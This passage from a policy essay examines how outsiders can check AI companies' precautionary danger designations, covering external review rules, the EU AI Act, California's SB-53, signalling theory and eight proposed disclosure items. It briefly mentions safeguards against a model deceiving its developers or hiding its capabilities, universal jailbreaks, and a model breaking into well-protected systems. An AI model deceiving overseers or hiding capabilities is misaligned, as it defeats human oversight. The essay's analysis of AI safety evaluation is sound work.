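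Finding someone else may be difficult, because few people understand both virology and AI testing, and companies already employ or consult many of them. The number of people with this expertise is growing, however. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and focused on testing whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not only whether it knows biology.

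### Testing the model

Outsiders who can use the model can test it themselves instead of relying on the company's results. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that have tested its models. The first two are government bodies, which may know things about attackers that a company doesn't.

Independent testers have already helped interpret companies' results, for example when the US institute gave o1-preview specialised DNA software and when SecureBio compared ChatGPT Agent with o3.

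Outside testers face the same problems as the company, often with less time. If they fail to get a dangerous result, they may not have drawn out everything the model can do. They also need a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, and only the company can provide that.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's published case relied on its own tests and on experts who had the model work on a browser and an operating system. Outsiders can still check part of that case in a way that has no equivalent in biology. If OpenAI reports a flaw to the software's makers, they can reproduce the attack without using Astra, which would confirm that the flaw is real and serious. To confirm that Astra found the flaw without human help, they would also need OpenAI's records of the test.

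Outsiders have the least evidence when a company never releases a model. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and did not plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Without a release, outsiders won't have the kind of public experience with Model 2 that reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

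### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Most outside review still happens because a company chooses to allow it. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions.

Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automating AI research, so a model could reach the weapons thresholds CB-1 or even CB-2 without triggering a mandatory review, no matter how much of the evidence Anthropic withheld. This gap is strange because a company has the best reasons to keep evidence secret when it concerns weapons, and outsiders are least able to check that evidence.

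In November Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold but placed Mythos 5.2 below it. The next Risk Report may need an outside review, depending on which of these statements Anthropic applies.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time. The August report includes a critique by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which shared at least one of Mowshowitz's concerns. The critique may have caught some mistakes, but readers have no more reason to trust it than the rest of the report.

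If a formal review does take place, the rules are fairly strong:

- The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, nor can the people doing the review, who also can't have close personal relationships with its staff.
- The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.
- Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.
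- They judge the evidence, the reasoning and whether the public redactions are justified.
- They can publish criticism freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

The last rule appears to exclude the kind of veto Anthropic had over METR's review. But the timing limits what reviewers can achieve. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before reviewers see it, and reviewers receive it up to a week after the board and the Trust do. They then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

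These rules apply only to the periodic Risk Reports, not to the system cards in which Anthropic usually announces its decision on a new model, so a model could be in use for months before an outsider formally reviewed that decision.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. By design, the check does not cover whether the company's conclusions were right. It might establish that the right people signed off on the CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5, but not that the model was below the threshold.

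### Why it is harder to show that a company was too strict

So far, most organised criticism has come from people who worry that companies are too lenient. They have places to publish, such as the policy institute where Brent and McKelvey argued that flawed safety assessments create a false sense of security. They can also support their case with a single example. If an ordinary user gets a model to give dangerous help, the company has to explain why its safeguards failed. Anthropic pays people to find universal jailbreaks.

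People who think a company has been too strict have much less evidence to draw on. The blog post *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* calls Anthropic's approach to biology a mixture of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". It says the company makes strong claims about biological risk but gives poor public evidence of competence in biology, and warns that this could lead to excessive regulation. The complaint about public evidence is partly fair, since outsiders can't examine much of what Anthropic relies on. But the post can't show that Anthropic's models are harmless, and neither can anyone else outside the company.

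An outsider contesting a designation would have to show that the risk is absent, which takes much more data than showing a risk with one alarming example. Biologists who wanted to rule out a five-percentage-point rise in novices' success rate would need roughly 470 participants, which would cost nearly $6 million at the per-person cost of Hong and colleagues' trial. They would also need a version of the model without filters, which the company might reasonably refuse to supply. Most customers would be using a different model by the time the biologists had a result.

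Companies keep the most realistic tests secret because the questions and correct answers could help an attacker. This is sensible, but it prevents a blocked researcher from rerunning the test that led to the block or checking whether the pass mark was reasonable.

Rival developers have the money and expertise to check a designation. Researchers at one of them have argued that studies of AI and biological risk are immature and often speculative, and that the language models of the time did not seem to pose an immediate risk. This is a reasonable criticism of claims that models are dangerous, but it doesn't rebut a company that says it can't rule out the danger, because the immature research is why it can't. Rivals also benefit if people believe the danger is exaggerated, so outsiders need to check their criticism too.

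Outsiders have hardly any formal way to contest a designation. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations from its filters, but this helps only those organisations and leaves the designation in place. Outside researchers can report concerns to Anthropic informally, while its staff have formal and anonymous channels, including one for possible violations of its safety commitments. Excessive caution generally doesn't violate those commitments, so an employee who thought a designated model was harmless would usually have no violation to report.

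Under its rules for external review, Anthropic asks reviewers to recommend ways of "further reducing identified risks", but it does not ask them whether a precaution is stricter than the evidence warrants. A reviewer could still object that a precaution is too strict under the general heading of disagreements.

Some of this imbalance is justified, because a mistaken clearance could contribute to mass deaths, while a mistaken designation usually blocks legitimate work. That difference is a good reason to demand strong evidence before lifting a safeguard, but not to deny people a way to present it.

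Blocked users will probably have more success challenging the safeguard than the designation. A group of virologists could show that a filter is too broad by collecting harmless requests that it blocked and describing the work they had to abandon. They would not need an unfiltered model, a laboratory trial, or proof of what the model can do. Anthropic has already narrowed one such filter, on Fable 5, without changing the model's designation.

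### The right to rebut in EU law

The EU's AI Act offers something closer to a formal appeal, although only to the company that makes the model. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Article 52 sets out what happens next:

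- The company notifies the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.
- It may add arguments that this particular model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.
- If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The company can then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months, and it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

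This resembles Anthropic's 2025 rule, because the model counts as risky until someone shows otherwise. But the company has to convince the Commission, whereas Anthropic only had to convince its own executives. The trigger is also easier to apply. Estimating how much computing went into a model can be difficult, but it is much simpler than deciding whether the model would significantly help a novice make a weapon.

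The rebuttal is unlikely to help a company with a leading model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra lacks them. A developer that used a great deal of computing to train a mediocre or highly specialised model would have a better case. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments that companies submit. Outsiders might therefore learn of a successful rebuttal only by noticing that a model is missing from the list.

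Researchers who can't use a model because of its filters have no part in this procedure. A company's success in it wouldn't help them much either, because the company could persuade the Commission and still keep its own designation and filters. The procedure protects companies from the regulator, but in a precautionary designation the company has classified its own model.

The Act also gives the Commission stronger powers to check a model than any private reviewer has. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by reporting a suspected risk, but the Act gives it no equivalent way to report that a company has restricted a model too heavily.

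### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB-53 instead holds large developers to the frameworks they have published. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with High cyber capability. These safeguards concern the model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do.

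OpenAI had designated the model as High only as a precaution, so the complaint raised the question of whether a precautionary designation brings all the duties of a High model. OpenAI said the disputed safeguards applied only if a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied with the law.

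If a precautionary designation does not trigger the framework's duties, a company can take credit for caution and then decide for itself which safeguards to apply. If it triggers all of them, a company that is unsure about a model risks a fine by saying so, so it might prefer to describe the model as below the threshold. A framework could avoid both problems by stating exactly which duties begin when the company can't rule out a capability, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

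A complaint of this kind can't force a court to choose between the readings, because only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties. The law is also little help against excessive caution, because a company doesn't normally break its framework by applying more protection than the framework requires.

SB-53 may not cover every promise a company makes. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB-53 in separate documents. If Anthropic's rules on external review appear only in the voluntary policy, California may have no power to enforce them.

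### Auditors for six companies

In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose results and incidents on an ongoing basis. In its own policy, Anthropic goes further and suggests that third parties should decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, although its executives currently make that decision for its own models.

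The White House has obtained a more limited promise. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment carries out a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

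The scope auditors are given will matter more than when they start. If they look only at internal controls, they can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results accurately and kept its safeguards on. Such an audit might have caught the missing survey answer, and a thorough one should have caught the filters that were off for eleven months.

To judge a designation, auditors would also need the unpublished test results, experts who can interpret them and, ideally, access to the model without its filters. Even then, they could not have determined whether Opus 4 would help a novice make a weapon, because the laboratory evidence did not exist, but they could have checked whether Anthropic was still investigating the question.

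## What a company would have to publish to be believed

Even when auditors can inspect a company, most people will see only what it publishes. If it says only that it can't rule out a danger, they learn little, because it could truthfully say this after finding alarming evidence, running weak tests, or barely testing at all. Readers need to know whether the company would have said the same about a harmless model.

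### When a warning carries information

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, whose ability they can't observe directly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a degree can help employers choose even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets out a model with two groups of workers. Each year of education costs the less able group *c*₁ in money and effort, and costs the abler group a smaller amount, *c*₂. Suppose employers pay an extra *W* to anyone with *e* years of education. If *c*₂*e* is less than *W* and *c*₁*e* is more than *W*, only the abler group will study, so employers can tell the groups apart. If education cost everyone the same, either both groups would study or neither would, and employers would learn nothing.

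Suppose two AI companies are each about to release a model, and only one has found serious signs of danger. In this example, which uses invented figures, a warning would bring either company $100 million in publicity and goodwill, and a delay would cost either one $500 million. The company that found no such signs would lose $400 million by warning and delaying, so it releases on schedule. The other company also expects the delay to save it $600 million in lawsuits and lost customers. It would gain $200 million overall, so it warns and delays, and readers can infer from the delay that it found serious signs of danger.

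The delay costs both companies the same amount, so it is informative only because the worried company alone expects to get something back. If the victims of an attack would bear all the losses, the worried company would have no financial reason to delay either. Legal liability can therefore make voluntary warnings more believable.

A warning without a delay may not help readers tell which companies have serious evidence. If a warning costs $5 million to prepare and companies gain $95 million from it whether or not they have such evidence, they will all issue one. If 10% of companies have serious evidence, a reader who sees a warning should then still put the probability that the company has it at 10%. If instead 90% of the companies with serious evidence warn and only 10% of the others do, a warning raises that probability to 50%.

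OpenAI announced ChatGPT Agent's High designation when it launched the product, so the warning could also serve as an advertisement. But when it issued its August notice about Astra, OpenAI also paused some of its own projects, which a company without evidence would have had less reason to do. Designations also become less informative as safeguards become routine. Anthropic already had the protections for Claude Opus 5, so designating the model added little burden and readers could learn little from it.

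A bare warning can be what game theorists call cheap talk, a message that is free to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information, but that it gets vaguer as the interests of sender and listener diverge. In their best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose this number measures how serious a danger is. Readers want their response to match it, but the company always wants a response that is 0.1 higher, perhaps because a powerful-sounding model attracts investors. The company can then credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it offered finer grades, it would be tempted to pick one that was slightly too high, and readers would stop believing them. If the company wants a response at least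 0.25 higher, readers can't learn anything from what it says.

Without outside checks, readers may reasonably believe only a vague claim such as "cannot rule out". A binding policy helps, and Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to ASL-3 once it had said it could not rule out the risk from a model. Publishing evidence that others can check also helps, because a company that wanted to exaggerate would have to falsify its records as well as choose alarming words.

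### Eight things to disclose

A notice should start with the exact capability the company can't rule out, including who would use the model and for what. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the company is worried about a beginner copying a known virus or a state laboratory designing a new one. If the threshold has several parts, the company should specify which part is in doubt.

The company should also publish what test result would have ruled the capability out, and when it chose that criterion. Otherwise, readers may suspect that it would have issued the same warning whatever the tests showed. If no result could have cleared the model, the company should say so. Anthropic came close to admitting this when it explained that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default. A company that doesn't want to reveal its criteria before testing can give them to a government institute, or publish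 a digital fingerprint of the document so that readers can later check that nobody changed the text.

Readers may also wonder whether the company picked its most alarming results. Suppose a harmless model has a 10% chance of an alarming result on each of 20 independent tests. The chance of at least one such result is 88%, so a company that reports only its alarming results will mislead people. It should list every test it ran, with the number of questions or participants, the effort it put into elicitation, and how well people did on the same task. The human scores also need scrutiny, because the model will look more dangerous than it is if the people had too little time or no reason to try hard.

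A company that cites "expert assessments" should disclose how many experts it asked, what they specialise in, how much their answers varied and whether any staff disagreed with the decision. Otherwise, the phrase could mean that twenty specialists agreed or that one of three was worried. Disclosing these details would have prevented the problem METR found in Anthropic's survey, where the company counted a missing answer as a no.

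If the company published a probability, or even a range, readers would know how likely it thinks the danger is and could apply their own standards, as Jeffrey wanted. They could also tell how strict the company is, because a company that can't rule out a danger it considers 2% likely must require a probability below 2% to rule one out.

To help readers judge whether the warning was mainly marketing, the company should describe its safeguards and report how many days of delay they caused, how much extra computing they required and what share of harmless requests its filters block. It should separate what it did because of the designation from what it would have done anyway, since only the added burden is evidence of concern. It should also state who bears that burden, because a filter that mostly inconveniences biologists is a weaker sign of the company's sincerity than a delay that costs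 it revenue.

Readers also need to know what further tests the company plans and when it will report on them. In May 2025 Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it gave no date for reporting the result, so readers could not tell whether the report was late.

Finally, the company should state what would lift the designation. Otherwise, a temporary precaution can become permanent by default. For Opus 4, Anthropic could have promised to return to the ordinary safeguards if a laboratory trial ruled out a five-percentage-point increase in novices' success. Even if Anthropic never ran such a large trial, outsiders would have known what evidence was missing, and someone else could have offered to fund the trial.

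All eight items can fit into a short notice. An invented one for a hacking threshold might read:

> We cannot rule out that this model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In June we told the UK AI Security Institute that we would rule this out if the model broke into none of 60 such systems, with ten attempts at each. It broke into two, while experienced human testers broke into five in the same time. The annex lists all our other tests. Nine of our twelve assessors think the model is below the threshold, and the twelve assessors' estimates of the probability that it is above range from 5% to 70%. We are delaying the release by three weeks, which will cost us about $80 million. By 30 September we will test 200 more systems, and we will lift the designation if the model breaks into fewer than three.

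The company's second test is stricter than its first, even though it allows two successes instead of none, because it is larger. With no successes in 60, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, compared with about 3% for two in 200. Readers can work this out only because the notice includes the sample sizes.

### How this compares with STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and marking, elicitation, the model's results, human or other baselines, and the interpretation of those results. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting all or most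 of the other requirements. McCaslin and colleagues think a report needs full marks on every criterion to contain enough information for independent scrutiny.

STREAM covers the first four items on the list well and includes invented sample answers. In one, the company registered beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of an untrained science student, would be strong evidence against the dangerous capability. A higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would call for more tests. In another, three of eight safety staff disagree with the decision. The company describes each objection, asks three outside experts to review them, and reports that the experts split two to one.

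A company should also disclose how long its staff had to consider the results before release, as STREAM recommends. A decision made in a few hours deserves less trust than one made in two weeks.

STREAM doesn't require a company to report the probability that the model has the capability, the cost of the safeguards, or a condition for lifting them. Its closest criterion covers what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. When three of STREAM's authors later applied it, they stressed evidence that would have led to a higher risk level. That emphasis is right for a company that calls its model safe, but readers of a precautionary designation mainly need to know what would have led to a lower level. STREAM's first version also omits tests in which experts try to draw out dangerous answers, and it covers uplift trials only with preliminary guidance in an appendix.

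In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For one test of laboratory procedures, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. No test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19.

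The missing details sometimes changed how the results looked. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test where the model picks one correct answer. On SecureBio's harder version, which asks for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though on the virology test the experts had taken the harder version.

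Sixteen of the 23 criteria had been at least partly met by one or more of the companies, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues found the same with safety frameworks, where a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, three times the median. But none of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have changed the conclusion. Opus 4 was the first model to be designated as a precaution. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test of the model, but its report did not explain how the results would combine into a verdict, which is the information a precautionary designation needs most.

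The scoring involves judgement, and the scorers had helped write the standard. They reduced this problem by sending their assessments to the companies for comment. They also thought that reports were becoming more detailed, so the scores may not describe today's system cards. STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test.

McCaslin and colleagues expected to update STREAM, but no second version seems to have appeared. More recent work is mostly broader. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state what a test is for, which version of the system they tested, and how uncertain the results are. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to other guides for the additional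 problems of testing agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines public records of tests on language models and shows which details are missing. It can't recover results that a company never published, and its planned links to registers of tests announced in advance won't work until someone builds those registers.

### Grading the evidence instead of giving a verdict

A company could also report the strength of its evidence on a scale. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has done this for decades with substances and activities that might cause cancer. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), a panel of experts considers studies of people, studies of animals and evidence on how the substance acts in the body, then assigns it to one of four groups. The table simplifies the criteria and gives the number of entries in each group as of about 2016,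 with a rough AI counterpart.

| IARC group | Typical evidence | Entries | Rough AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: causes cancer | Sufficient evidence in people | 118 | Testers saw the model do the dangerous task (Astra in September) |
| 2A: probably causes cancer | Two kinds of supporting evidence, at least one from people or human cells | 75 | Strong proxy tests, plus a laboratory trial showing uplift (no published case) |
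| 2B: possibly causes cancer | One kind of supporting evidence | 288 | Strong proxy tests but no laboratory trial (Opus 4 in 2025) |
| 3: not classifiable | Anything weaker | 503 | Weak or unclear tests |

"Cannot rule out" could describe a model in any of the last three rows. A scale would separate these cases and let a company report progress between a first suspicion and a confirmation. It would also distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of safety. IARC states that Group 3 "is not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety" and that it often means there are large gaps in the research. If a substance has been studied thoroughly and shown no sign of danger, the experts may add a sentence to say so.

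IARC used to have a fifth group for substances that probably don't cause cancer. In 2016 it contained one substance out of 985, partly because it's hard to show that something is harmless, but also because IARC mostly reviews substances that people already suspect.

The main drawback is that people misread the scale. IARC grades how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (2016), an unfinished article by a risk communication specialist, describes the misreading as confusing "How sure are you?" with "How bad is it?" IARC put processed meat in Group 1, along with tobacco. According to IARC's press release, eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. For an American, that means a lifetime risk of about 5.3% instead of 4.5%. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by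 1,500% to 3,000%.

Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, reviewed a viral article that claimed processed meat was as harmful as cigarettes, though the World Health Organization had explicitly said it was not. People also misunderstood IARC's 2011 statement that mobile phones were "possibly carcinogenic", and respondents to an online survey greatly overestimated how large the risk might be. *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* accuses IARC of writing its meat announcement so that people would misunderstand it. The paper can't prove that motive, but the press release did give a relative increase without the absolute risk.

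Readers could mistake OpenAI's labels High and Critical for levels of risk, although they describe capabilities. A better notice would rate the evidence and the possible harm separately, for example "limited evidence of a capability that could contribute to thousands of deaths", and then give the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

IARC's procedure may be more useful to copy than its labels. Experts with a conflict of interest can share what they know, but they can't draft the sections on cancer data or take part in the classification. IARC also leaves decisions about regulation to others. At an AI company, people with a stake in the release date interpret the evidence, choose the label and decide on the safeguards. IARC's experts still disagree, and only 15 of 22 voted to put processed meat in Group 1. If a company published such a count, readers could see how much its experts disagreed,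 which they can't when it writes only "we".

### Warning levels below CB-2

The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes grading the capability instead of the evidence. It argues that a threshold like CB-2 makes it too easy to conclude that a model is below it. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires evidence that it could help with every stage of making a novel weapon, so a company can conclude that the model hasn't crossed it by pointing to one stage where the evidence is missing. A company can do this in good faith, because nobody can ethically test the whole process.

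One proposal would keep CB-2 but add levels below it, each tied to a single obstacle and to measurements such as how long a task takes or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would set the triggers in advance. Once a model reached one, the company would have to justify not adding protection.

The exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus shows how a published warning level might work. The graders' estimates implied that Mythos 5 had made the work at least 20 times faster. If Anthropic had published a warning level of a tenfold speed-up beforehand, the model would have exceeded it, and the broad biology filters on Fable 5 would have followed from that rule instead of the company's discretion. A stricter rule would require a control group, since the graders only estimated how long the work would take without AI.

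Defining the levels is the hard part, and the post's author admits to lacking the expertise to do it. If the triggers are too sensitive, nearly every new model will set them off and the warnings will mean little. Measurable levels would help most where a company can attach a modest safeguard to each one, but they don't settle how much evidence should justify a long delay.

### Marking the Astra announcements

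The table scores OpenAI's notice of 7 August 2026 and its follow-up of 1 September on the eight items. As in STREAM, a full answer earns one point and a partial answer earns half a point.

| Item | 7 August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Exact capability | Half: quotes the threshold, but not which of its two conditions is in doubt | Full: unknown flaws across many well-protected systems |
| Result that would have ruled it out | None | None |
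| All test results | None: refers only to recent evaluations | Half: some results, no full list or human baseline |
| Range of expert views, dissent | None: mentions "expert assessments" | None: describes what the model did, not what the experts concluded |
| Probability | None | None |
| Safeguards and their cost | Half: lists safeguards and paused work | Half: more detail, and warns users of interruptions |
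| Further tests, with a date | Half: promises outside testing, no date | Half: promises more detail at launch |
| What would lift the designation | None | None |
| Total | 1.5 of 8 | 2.5 of 8 |

The August score is low, but OpenAI published the notice within a day of reaching its conclusion. Even so, it could easily have said which of the two conditions it was worried about, how many experts it had consulted and whether they agreed, since it must have known all this by then. It could also have set a date for its next update.

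The September total understates how convincing that announcement is, because OpenAI had by then seen Astra break into well-protected software. Such direct evidence matters more than several of the other items combined. The list is most useful when nobody has seen the dangerous ability directly, as is usually the case in biology.

The September post still leaves important gaps. OpenAI didn't report how many systems its experts had Astra attack, so readers can't tell whether it succeeded against two out of two or two out of fifty. They also can't tell how much help the experts gave. In August OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model, but the September post includes no results from them. OpenAI left further details of its safety testing for Astra's system card, so the table covers only the two announcements.

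Companies can report hacking tests in more detail than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one system card with about 14 pages on such tests. Those pages cover the tools the model could use, the scores of other models, and trials on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines.

### What companies have reason to withhold

Most of the eight items, such as a count of dissenting experts or the date of the next test, can't help anyone build a weapon. But some details could help an attacker. A list of the steps at which a model gave good advice about a virus would show an attacker when to rely on the model, and an unknown software flaw is dangerous to disclose until someone fixes it. For such details, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, suggests publishing one example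 question per test and blacking out hazardous parts, such as the name of the virus.

Under STREAM, a company can leave out sensitive information without losing marks if it gives the information to an independent body, which then confirms the relevant point in the report. The confirmation needs to be specific, because "we reviewed the tests" is much weaker than "we saw all the results, and the omitted ones support the company's conclusion". A reviewer can't remove the risk that the warning draws attackers to the model, but a warning published without supporting evidence carries that risk too.

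The trade secrets are mostly elicitation methods, since a way to get better answers from a model is valuable to competitors. A reviewer solves most of this problem, because the company can publish a general description, such as the tools its testers used and the hours they spent, and let the reviewer judge whether the full method was good enough. SecureBio already assesses models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has published reports independently of the developers. The company still has to trust the reviewer to keep its secrets, and every extra person with access adds a small security risk.

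Publishing a test can also spoil it. If the questions and answers end up in a later model's training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing a single example question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. Scores, sample sizes and human baselines don't reveal the answers. A reviewer could keep the full set of questions private and reuse it on later models, which would also show whether the company had made the test easier.

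The most serious objection is that demanding more information could discourage early warnings. If OpenAI had needed complete answers to all eight items, it might have said nothing about Astra until September. Lawyers may also object to publishing a probability, because victims of an attack could quote it in court. A company might then decide it is safer not to study the risk too closely.

On the first day, a company could publish the capability, the immediate safeguards and the date of its next update, and then publish the rest within, say, 30 days. It could give a reviewer the raw results immediately, so that it couldn't quietly change its account in the meantime. A law would have to give companies some protection from lawsuits if they report doubts promptly and in good faith, without excusing them for ignoring the danger.

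The same requirements should apply when a company concludes that a model is below a threshold. If only warnings required full disclosure, a company could avoid the work and embarrassment by declaring its model safe. Anthropic should therefore have to explain what result would have put Mythos 5 above CB-2, in as much detail as it explains what would lift a designation.
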